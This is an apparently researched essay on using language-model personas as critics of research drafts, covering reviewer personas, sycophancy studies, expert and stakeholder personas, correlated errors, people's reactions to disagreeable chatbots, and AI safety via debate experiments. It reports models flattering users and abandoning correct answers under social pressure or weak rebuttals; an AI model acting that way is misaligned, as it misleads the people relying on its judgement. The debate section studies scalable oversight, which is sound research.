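The critical reviewer's verdicts matched the conference's decisions 53.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for rejecting every paper. The permissive reviewer matched 46.8%, compared with 45.5% for accepting every paper. The default reviewer matched 70.6%, so the model could evidently tell many stronger papers from weaker ones. The instruction to be critical removed almost all of that ability from its verdicts, so a rejection from this critic is almost no evidence of a flaw.

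A review with a worthless verdict could still contain useful objections. However, when another language model compared the reviews on qualities such as depth and helpfulness, it ranked the critical persona twelfth of the thirteen. This ranking is weaker evidence against the critical role than the verdicts are, because the same model ranked the average human reviewer's text below that of most of the personas, even though the humans' verdicts matched the conference's 83.9% of the time.

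### How a critic gives way

A model can agree with an author in several ways, some harder to notice than others. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B three sycophantic roles. One agreed out of warmth, one flattered people to win their approval and one tried to avoid conflict. They tested each role in the same 948 situations involving social pressure, and compared the roles with a neutral version of the model and one instructed to resist sycophancy.

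On an index of sycophancy, the three roles scored between 0.79 and 0.99, depending on the kind of pressure. The neutral version scored about 0.35 and the resistant version about 0.05, so a direct instruction can work well, at least on this model. Flattery and appeals to status drew the most sycophancy, and moral arguments drew the least.

GPT-4o-mini, which had rated the replies, also tried to identify the role behind each one from five options. It recognised the flatterer 72% of the time and the warm role 49%, but the conflict-avoider only 19%, which is about chance. The conflict-avoider was supposed to sound hedged and cautious, as a careful reviewer also does. An author would probably notice if her critic began to praise her, but she might not notice if it qualified an objection until nothing was left of it.

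A critic faces more pressure to concede once the author argues back. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, isolated the effect of conversation. They collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed, chosen so that the first model was right about half the time. In one version, a user challenged the first model with the second model's answer. In the other, the first model saw both answers side by side and picked the better one. The eight models they tested, including GPT-4.1, adopted the rival answer more often when it came from a user. The models also conceded more often when the challenge included detailed reasoning, even if the reasoning was wrong, and casual remarks swayed them more than formal critiques did.

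This complicates the rule that a critic should change its mind only for new facts or reasons. Suppose the tutoring paper's author replies that she controlled for the previous year's marks, so motivation can't explain the gap. This reason is new but insufficient, because two pupils with the same marks can differ in how hard they intend to work. A critic that accepts anything resembling an argument would drop a valid objection. Kim and Khashabi's comparison suggests that the author could guard against this by pasting the objection and her reply into a new conversation, without revealing which is hers, and asking which is stronger.

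AI reviewers of whole papers soften in a similar way. In *ReviewerToo*, a model playing the author wrote a rebuttal to the reviews, and the reviewers then accepted more papers that the conference had rejected. The theorist persona's agreement with the conference's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 71.9 to 63.6. Some of those rebuttals may have answered an objection. But in *When AI reviews science*, even rebuttals with no substance raised scores by about half a point out of ten on average, and they never lowered a score.

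A critic can also abandon an objection without accepting the author's reply, for instance by saying the matter is unclear. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which studied eight models, counts a reply as giving way only if the model moves from a right answer to a wrong one. Adding abandoned answers to the count can reverse a comparison. The author loses the objection either way, so a test of critics should report both figures.

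### Whether an expert persona knows more

Authors may ask a model to play an expert as well as a harsh critic. A prompt such as "You are a professor of statistics" can only change which parts of its training the model draws on, so it adds no knowledge of statistics.

Giving a model an expert role often has little effect on its accuracy on questions with right answers. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested expert personas on nine open models and 27 tasks in subjects such as law, biology and algebra. Depending on the model and the type of expert, accuracy rose or did not change significantly on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of the tasks when it played an expert in the relevant branch of a subject. But Gemma-2-27B got significantly worse on 22% of the tasks when it played a very narrow specialist, and improved on only half as many.

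Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, could do more damage, lowering accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. This figure overstates the usual risk because the researchers took the worst result from a set of names or colours, but it is still a reason not to give a simulated referee irrelevant personal details.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found more consistent harm. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a minimal expert description and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small model with no persona correctly gave 35/36 as the probability that two dice total at least 3. When it played a mathematics expert, it counted nine ways to roll less than 3, although there is only one. Hu and colleagues suggest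 that a persona makes the model concentrate more on following instructions and less on recalling facts.

The same kind of persona improved writing, tone and formatting, so it could make a review look more professional while making it less accurate. By contrast, models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning did better at reasoning, coding and science with any persona, but a persona with expertise in the right field helped no more than one from another field. The gain seems to have come from the longer prompt rather than the expertise.

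Results on exam questions may understate the value of expert personas for reviewing, because a review is open-ended writing. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real requests in which users had assigned the model a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and made a copy of each without the role. Eight models answered both versions over several turns, and a language model graded the answers with checklists. Ji and colleagues checked a sample of those grades against human judgements.

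The personas gave most models' answers more expert depth, meaning better priorities and more attention to trade-offs and unusual cases. The gain was 18 to 20 percentage points of the scale for four Qwen3.5 models, 10.5 for Gemini 3 Flash and 7.7 for GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. Longer answers did not account for the overall gain.

One user wanted code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic forecasting method. When the prompt included the words "as a data scientist", the model's response warned that large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can endanger patients with brain injuries. The model must have learned this in training, but the request without a role did not elicit it. A persona could similarly help the tutoring paper's author by prompting the model to mention self-selection.

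All eight models became 17 to 30 percentage points less likely to obey explicit instructions, such as a limit on the number of sentences, when given the role. A critic needs to follow such instructions, since an author may want no more than five objections, each with a quotation from the draft. Answers also tended to include more unsupported statistics, names and citations, mainly because they were longer. Whether their factual claims became more accurate depended on which model graded them.

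Ji and colleagues compared a role with no role, so plain instructions might have produced the same depth. Instead of asking the model to act as a statistician, the author could ask it to check how pupils came to enrol, whether the two groups differed beforehand and what else changed during the year. To do that, she has to know what a statistician would check, and a persona may be most useful when she doesn't.

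### Simulating a particular reader

When a model plays a stakeholder, such as a parent, the author hopes to learn how such people would react to her argument.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared simulated people with the real people they represented. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Participants read three Reddit comments on each topic, gave their views again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each person's responses from a persona that listed the person's demographic details, personality traits, familiarity with the topic and initial view.

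Five of the six models showed no significant bias in either direction. All six were less accurate at predicting individuals' views, with average errors between 0.64 and 0.90 points on a five-point scale. When the models also had to guess people's initial views, all six failed and predicted too few strong opinions. Removing the demographic details, the personality traits or both from the personas of three models had no consistent effect on bias.

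Those details had little to do with how the real participants changed their minds, so they would have had little effect in an accurate simulation too. So the result doesn't rule out that personas help where background matters more, as it might when parents judge a school programme.

The results for ranking comments are more discouraging, because the models' rankings had essentially no correlation (between −0.04 and 0.02) with those of the people they were simulating. A simulated parent is therefore probably a poor guide to which argument would persuade a real one. It can still suggest questions for the author to ask real parents, such as whether tutoring leaves pupils less time for homework. If she has already interviewed some, their stated opinions would probably be more useful in the prompt than their ages and occupations.

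### Why five personas are not five critics

Combining the verdicts of several personas played by one model, such as a statistician, a parent and a hostile referee, is likely to help less than combining the verdicts of several people. A group of people usually does better than one person because its members make different mistakes, but the personas share the same training and so are likely to share many of the same mistakes.

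A standard result in statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose that n critics each score a draft, that the error in each score has variance σ², and that the errors of any two critics have correlation r. The error in their average score then has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent critics would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent critics:

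m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With five personas and a correlation of r = 0.6, the effective number is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. More personas would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, about 1.7 here.

The formula assumes that all the critics are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation and that the author averages their scores. It also leaves out any bias the critics share. If the model is too lenient towards research on education, all five personas will probably be too lenient, and averaging won't correct it.

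Averages matter less to an author looking for flaws, because only one persona has to notice the problem. If each of the five has a 40% chance of spotting the flaw about motivated pupils, and they work independently, at least one will spot it 92% of the time. If instead they all spot it or all miss it together 60% of the time, and work independently otherwise, the correlation is again 0.6, and the chance that at least one spots the flaw falls to 61%.

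The figure of 0.6 is only an illustration, but *ReviewerToo* provides indirect evidence that the real correlation can be high. Three of its personas, a theorist, an empiricist and one concerned with clear explanation, matched the conference's decisions 71.9%, 67.6% and 70.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of the three would have matched about 78% of the time, but it matched only 71.2%, slightly less than the theorist alone.

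The three personas must have disagreed with the conference on many of the same papers, although the conference may have been wrong about some of them. If it rejected a good paper, every reviewer who liked that paper would appear to be wrong. A vote among all the personas matched 75.1% of the conference's decisions, so a wider range of roles may have helped.

Pohl and colleagues similarly found that each model tended to judge the same comments convincing whichever persona it was given, while the real participants disagreed with one another much more. A panel of simulated parents could therefore give an author a false impression of consensus.

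Models from different companies may make a better panel, but they are not fully independent either. The organisers of Agents4Science, a conference for papers with AI authors, gave the same reviewing instructions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that the models' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.48. GPT-5 was much harsher than Gemini, with an average score of 2.30 compared with 4.23.

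The 0.48 can't be used as r in the formula because it reflects both shared errors and shared recognition of good work. Two reviewers who made no errors would give identical scores, so their correlation would be 1. To measure r for flaw-finding, a researcher would have to plant errors in drafts, record which ones each critic missed and correlate the misses. The tutoring paper's author could get a rough estimate by planting a few errors in her own draft. If all five personas missed the same ones, she would do better to consult another model or a colleague than to add a sixth persona.

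## How people respond to a chatbot told to disagree

A model can keep to a critical role and find real flaws but still not help, because the author finds it unpleasant or unfair and stops listening. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared how people reacted to a chatbot instructed to judge their claims on the merits and to more agreeable versions of the same model. The stricter chatbot was much better at sticking to correct answers, but people liked it less.

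### One model with four sets of instructions

Naveed and Fain used GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model that is no longer current. They varied only its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. Unlike the characters Shah and colleagues tested, these personas had no biography, and their prompts covered only how to treat the user.

The objective persona's prompt put accuracy above agreement. The model had to point out flawed assumptions even if the user had not asked, and could change its position only for a genuine reason, not because the user repeated a claim more forcefully. It also had to be direct and respectful, without unnecessary praise. The soft-sycophantic persona had to start by agreeing and raise any concerns gently, while the hard-sycophantic persona could never tell users they were wrong. The baseline had no persona prompt.

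The objective persona was free to agree with a sound argument, so it was not a devil's advocate. An author might get a similar critic from a prompt that leaves the verdict open.

Naveed and Fain tested how well each persona resisted pressure using TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. After the model answered each question, a simulated user argued repeatedly for an incorrect or alternative answer. By the end, the objective persona was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the soft-sycophantic persona 44.7% and the hard-sycophantic persona 8.7%. On exam questions without pressure from a user, all four scored between 53% and 55%, so the prompts mainly affected how easily the model gave in to pressure.

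The objective persona changed its answer within the first two turns on about 29% of the questions, so it did not simply stick to its first answers. It finished with only 18% wrong, which means that in at least a tenth of the conversations it changed its answer and still ended up right.

Naveed and Fain also repeated the test in which Sharma and colleagues told a model that they liked or disliked a piece of work. When the user wrote "I really like" the work, the baseline's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed a difference. With the objective persona, the figure was 65.2%, where 50% would mean that the remark had no effect. But when the user expressed dislike, the feedback became more negative in about 98% of comparisons for the baseline and 93% for the objective persona. A prompt like this one may reduce the effect of an author's enthusiasm on the feedback,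 but if she mentions that she is unhappy with her draft, she will probably still get a harsher review of it.

### Lower ratings and similar rates of opinion change

In the first of two studies with people, 200 Americans each discussed three proposals with one of the personas: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Before and after each discussion, they rated how much they agreed with the proposal and how confident they were in that opinion. In the second study, 198 other people got feedback on emails from the personas. The table compares the results with accuracy under pressure.

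| Result | Objective | Baseline | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Discussions that changed an opinion rating | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions that lowered confidence | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Average gain in email score (0–5) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Average words added to an email | 14.7 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 8.8 |

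People who discussed the proposals with the objective persona rated it significantly less respectful and less satisfying than people assigned to each of the other personas rated theirs. On five-point scales, its ratings were 0.78 points lower than the baseline's for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, after adjusting for the topic and people's initial views. Its averages were still above the midpoint, between 3.66 and 3.76.

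The question about respect asked whether the chatbot had treated "my viewpoint respectfully". Some people may have answered no because it had criticised their viewpoint, however politely. Others may have found it curt, since its prompt also discouraged praise and padding. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't distinguish dislike of the disagreement from dislike of the tone.

The four personas did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions (p = 0.671), but the objective persona moved people towards disagreeing with the proposals by 0.36 points on the five-point scale, compared with the baseline. A critic can evidently influence opinions without increasing the number of people who change their minds. These questions have no right answer, so the shift doesn't show that anyone's opinion improved.

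People's confidence fell in roughly 22 discussions with the objective persona, compared with 5 with the baseline. The adjusted odds of a fall were about five times as high with the objective persona, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 13.6, and the overall test for differences among the four personas narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.056). Criticism may not fully explain these falls, because confidence also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the hard-sycophantic persona, which was instructed never to challenge anyone. An unusually low baseline figure may account for part of the difference between the objective persona and the baseline. On average, confidence rose by 0.38 points, with no significant difference among the personas.

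### What the email scores can and can't rule out

Participants in the email study wrote to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They drafted each email alone, then revised it with at least two rounds of feedback from their assigned persona, which was instructed not to rewrite it for them. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, graded every first and final draft using the scoring guide for the email task in the TOEFL English test. It graded one draft at a time, with no information about which persona had given the feedback or whether the draft was first or final.

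Emails improved by an average of 0.30 points on a five-point scale, and their final quality did not differ significantly among the personas (p = 0.959). After adjustment for first-draft quality, emails revised with the objective persona scored 0.03 points higher than those revised with the baseline (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18). A large advantage for the objective persona is therefore unlikely, but the study does not rule out a worthwhile one, since 0.18 points, though small on this scale, would be more than half of the average improvement.

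The task gave a good critic few flaws to find. Nearly two-thirds of the participants described their English as advanced, and the scoring guide covers elaboration, grammar, vocabulary and politeness. The tutoring paper could earn full marks under that guide even if it credited the tutors with an improvement that came from motivation. For this study, every persona also had extra instructions to help the participant improve the email, so even the hard-sycophantic one may have pointed out mistakes.

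The scores are also uncertain because a model assigned them, and Naveed and Fain did not compare them with human scores. Random grading errors would make a real difference between personas harder to detect. The grader may also share some preferences with the model that gave the feedback, since both come from OpenAI, and so may give higher scores to emails that follow the advice even when a human reader would not prefer them. That would probably raise the scores in all four groups. The study had no group that revised without feedback, so it is unclear how much of the 0.30-point gain came from the feedback and how much from revising the email at all.

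### Arguing about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that was told more explicitly to challenge people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the three experiments, which involved 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, some with one that questioned them, and some with one that had no special instructions. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and extended the design to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

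Rathje and colleagues write in their abstract that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the reverse. They do not name the comparison there. If they compared the disagreeable chatbots only with the sycophantic ones, flattery could account for the whole difference, and disagreement might have had no effect.

Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, quotes figures from the paper showing that disagreement had its own effect on extremity. People who talked to the disagreeable chatbot became 2.28 points less extreme relative to the control condition. The sycophantic chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points, and the chatbot with no special instructions did not raise it significantly.

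The effect on certainty is less clear. Iyer quotes an increase of 4.04 percentage points with the sycophantic chatbot but gives no figure for the disagreeable one. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the same research more cautiously, writing that prompted chatbots "sometimes" shifted attitudes. The fall in certainty fits the number game, in which Batista and Griffiths found that contradiction lowered players' confidence. But the effects on extremity were small, and a less extreme opinion about gun control is not necessarily more accurate.

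The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or opposed the person's view, while others only validated or disagreed. When both chatbots gave facts, attitudes ended up more extreme with the sycophantic one than with the disagreeable one, but not when neither did. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots because of the validation. If the same is true of research, an author could ask a critic for a friendlier tone without losing much, as long as it still presents the evidence against her argument. A direct test would need a chatbot that combined validation with opposing facts.

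People regarded the disagreeable chatbots as highly biased and the sycophantic ones as unbiased. The first judgement was partly justified, because the researchers had told those chatbots to take the other side. But people missed the same one-sidedness when it favoured them. Similarly, the tutoring paper's author might think a critic is prejudiced against education research if it questions her comparison, but see nothing odd in a reviewer that lists only the strengths of her design.

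This impression of bias can weaken a critic's influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the stronger of two experimental treatments lowered people's ratings of a model's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations and their willingness to have AI challenge their opinions again by 0.20. Participants in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) likewise trusted an opposing chatbot less than the alternatives and thought it communicated less well.

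### Which chatbot people choose

Ratings of a single chatbot don't show which one people would choose if they could compare several. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal problem with three versions of GPT-4o, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. The versions had no descriptive labels and appeared in random order. After three exchanges with each, 54.6% of people chose to continue with the sycophantic version. The reported test statistic implies that 125 people chose one of the other two versions and 102 chose the other, so at least one person in five preferred the challenging version.

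People who chose the sycophantic version tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. This seems to contradict the finding that people see disagreeable chatbots as biased, but these people had liked the challenging version best, had just seen the alternatives, and were discussing their own problems rather than party politics.

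Familiarity does not seem to make a challenging chatbot more popular. Ibrahim and colleagues also assigned people to one of the three versions for 12 conversations over three weeks. Helpfulness ratings were consistently higher in the sycophantic group than in the challenging group, and they did not rise over time. But dropout rates did not differ significantly among the three groups, so paid participants, at least, will put up with a critic they find less helpful.

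*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing that people can prefer worse advice. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. On seven-point scales, those who read the supportive reply rated themselves about two points more in the right and about one and a half points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the reply higher in quality and trusted its source more.

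The effects were smaller but in the same direction when 800 other people discussed real conflicts from their own lives over eight exchanges. None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot, so the difference could come from support making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both. Either way, people responded to the criticism even though they rated it as worse. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

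Unlike Naveed and Fain, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies separately from their content. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. It did reduce one advantage of the supportive reply, which was that people had more trust in the adviser's integrity. A friendlier manner might therefore help a critic win some trust without weakening its objections.

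Another experiment bears on whether people take a chatbot's disagreement as seriously as a colleague's. Cheng and colleagues showed 801 people model-written replies labelled as coming from either an AI or another person. People rated the supposedly human replies higher in quality and trustworthiness, but the label did not significantly change how they judged their own behaviour. Because the replies did not come from an assigned devil's advocate, the experiment doesn't show whether a hostile persona has the problem Nemeth found with human advocates.

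People do not want unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found that users rated a chatbot told to be more sycophantic as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. Naveed and Fain's sycophantic personas did not get significantly higher ratings than the baseline. Ordinary chatbots may already agree about as much as people want. If so, an author who compares one with a serious critic will notice the critic's unpleasantness more than the ordinary chatbot's bias.

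### Choosing a critic by how useful it feels

These ratings may exaggerate how much researchers dislike critics, because few participants had asked for criticism. Someone who types "find the problems in this argument" expects it. The design students who worked with Han and Martelaro's confrontational agent, for instance, mostly enjoyed it. But an author who expects criticism may still misjudge which critic is right. The tutoring paper's author may well remember a critic that suggested adding a sentence about other towns as more useful than one that questioned how the pupils came to enrol, because the first left her feeling she had improved the paper.

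Choosing the critic whose feedback hurts most would be equally wrong. Naveed and Fain's objective persona was unpopular and did not produce detectably better emails, and the critical reviewer in *ReviewerToo* rejected papers almost regardless of their quality.

An author can choose better by testing each critic on an old draft whose main flaw she has since discovered, without mentioning that she wrote it. A good critic should raise that flaw, and stop raising it once she has repaired the draft. To keep tone from influencing her choice, she could ask a colleague to remove the critics' names and rewrite their objections in the same plain style before she compares them.

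## Two AI debaters before a human judge

When a simulated critic raises an objection, the author still has to decide whether it is right, perhaps on a statistical point that the model understands better than she does. She could have a second model answer the critic and then judge between them. AI safety researchers have studied this arrangement since 2018 because they want people to be able to check answers from AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Their experiments mostly use questions with known answers, so they can measure whether debates between models lead people to the right answers.

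### How debate and consultancy work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the procedure. Most later experiments use a version with four steps:

1. The experimenter gives two AI debaters the same question and assigns them opposing answers.
2. In each round, both debaters argue for their own answers and try to rebut each other.
3. After a few rounds, a judge who knows less about the subject than the debaters chooses an answer.
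4. The debater whose answer the judge chose wins.

The proposal depends on the claim in *AI safety via debate* that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose a debater defending the tutoring paper says that the two groups of pupils were alike at the start. The opponent can refute this with one important difference, while the defender has to explain every difference away. Since each debater attacks the weakest step in the other's case, the dispute should narrow to a point small enough for the judge to check.

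Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can settle problems in the class NP by checking a single argument. Watching two perfect debaters would let the same judge settle any problem in PSPACE, which is probably a much larger class. Real debaters are not perfect, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) soon asked whether the truth would keep its advantage when statements are hard to check.

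Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single consultant argues for one answer, and the judge questions it before deciding whether to accept that answer. The experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a similar position to the judge's. That includes an author who asks a chatbot whether her comparison is sound.

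Early results were mixed. In the 2018 paper, two programs argued about images before a third program that saw only six pixels, and their arguments raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The first debates about reading passages often failed to beat simpler methods, according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). Michael and colleagues then had people, many of them from a university debating team, argue about short stories that the judges had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy, but when GPT-4 did the arguing, they were equally accurate after either procedure. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used a later version of GPT-4 in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and their judges were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. In both story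 experiments, software checked the debaters' quotations, so a debater could choose misleading evidence but could not pass off an invented quotation as genuine.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

An author has strong opinions about her own paper, unlike someone judging a debate about an obscure short story. To test debate on judges who already held opinions, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 participants for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Half had mainstream views on COVID-19, in line with the scientific consensus, and half were sceptics.

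In each session, a judge decided whether a claim was true and rated their confidence. One claim, for example, was about how well homemade masks block the virus. The judge then spent three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, all running on GPT-4o and citing reference sources. The judge could ask them questions before deciding again. The study collected 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

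| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The improvement of 15.2 percentage points that the abstract reports for mainstream judges is the gap between their final scores after debate and after consultancy. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, about the same as the sceptics' 7.0. The gap is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy. Among sceptics, debate's lead of 4.7 points over consultancy was not significant (p = 0.2). Debate's advantage also did not differ significantly between the two groups in a model that accounted for repeated judgements by the same people (p = 0.13).

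Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. The published figures imply that they went from wrong to right about equally often, in 15.5% of debate sessions and 15.4% of consultancy sessions. Debate therefore did better among these judges almost entirely because they abandoned right answers less often.

Debate also helped judges estimate more accurately how likely they were to be right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and what turned out to be true, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time.

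The experiment had no comparison group that only read the reference sources or reconsidered the claim alone, so some of the 6.9-point gain may have come from new information or a second look. The experiment also doesn't show whether the debaters' rebuttals mattered. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a comparison that would help, double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer and neither side replies to the other.

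### Unfamiliar science and technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten subjects that most of them knew little about, including nuclear fusion, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. Each person took part in only one session.

Participants first chose between two general statements, for instance that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers used these choices to balance the number of people who started with true and false beliefs. Participants then chose between two specific statements, for instance that in the 1970s the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, or that it funded research into them and gave up. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, followed three rounds of argument by Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. The researchers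 told them not to look anything up.

| Procedure | People | Accuracy before and after | Average confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% → 58.4% | 53 → 57 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57 → 73 |

Only the first of these changes in accuracy was significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple comparisons). The second procedure tested whether a debate on one point would help people answer a different question about the same subject. The final accuracy of people asked the different question was similar to that of people asked the original one, but was not significantly better than chance.

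The groups started at different levels of accuracy, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. People in the debate group began below 50%, so even switching answers at random would have raised their score. They finished with 53 of 92 right, which is not clearly better than guessing or than the consultancy group's 39 of 80. A simple test comparing the two groups' counts gives a p-value of about 0.25.

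Better evidence for debate comes from who changed their answers. After debate, 19 of the 54 people who had started with the wrong answer switched, compared with 4 of the 38 who had started with the right one. If the debates had merely unsettled people, the two rates should have been similar, as they were after consultancy (16 of 39 and 18 of 41). The next table gives these rates for both experiments. The COVID-19 rates are calculated from the published percentages.

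| Share of judges who switched | Debate, started right | Debate, started wrong | Consultancy, started right | Consultancy, started wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream | 13% | 43% | 36% | 42% |
| COVID-19, sceptical | 17% | 46% | 25% | 49% |
| Science and technology | 11% | 35% | 44% | 41% |

People corrected about as many wrong answers after debate as after consultancy, and slightly fewer in two of the three groups. But those who started with the right answer were much more likely to keep it after debate than after consultancy. If this carries over to research, debate may do more to keep an author from abandoning a sound argument than to help her recognize a flawed one.

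Confidence after a debate was a useful signal of accuracy. When Carro and colleagues pooled judgements from the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61.3% were right. Among judgements with a confidence of at least 85, 75.0% were right, but only 27.6% of judgements reached that level. Confidence could also rise without any gain in accuracy, as it did with consultancy, which produced the largest rise. People who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more accuracy than the others, but this difference was not significant.

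Discussing the debate afterward did not significantly improve accuracy. In one condition, small groups read a debate, answered individually and then talked for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, which was not significant after correction (p = 0.118), and was 62.2% after the discussion. In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion, but neither increase was significant.

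Results looked better when the researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three after the fact and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3% (p = 0.028 for each increase). These results suggest that an author with three willing colleagues should collect their verdicts separately before they talk. They don't independently confirm that debate works, because the groups reused answers from the other conditions.

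Having a model judge the debate would be easier, but debate had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0% (p = 0.068) and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Some of these judges could already answer most of the questions, which left little room for improvement. Newer models may do better.

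Panels of AI judges suffered from shared errors, as panels of personas do. The researchers gave some judges true beliefs about each subject and others false ones. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When the copies were allowed to disagree, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right (25.8%) than when they were wrong (17.7%). Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from several models, but those judges also had different personas, so the mixture of models may not be the reason.

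### When the adviser is usually right

Consultancy did badly in these experiments partly because the researchers had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time. This gave them enough wrong answers to study and kept a judge who always believed the consultant from scoring well. But people would not keep using an adviser that was wrong half of the time, so debate's advantage over such a consultant does not show that debate is better than asking a good model.

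The COVID-19 experiment shows how much depends on this choice. When the consultant was right, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 61% to 37%. If q is the share of questions on which the consultant is right, judges' overall accuracy should be about

q × 84% + (1 − q) × 37%.

At q = 0.5 this gives about 60%, below the 70.1% judges achieved with debate. At q = 0.75 it gives about 72%, slightly above debate. Judges would be equally accurate with either method if the consultant were right about 70% of the time. The calculation assumes that judges would respond the same way to a more reliable consultant, although they would probably trust it more if they knew its record.

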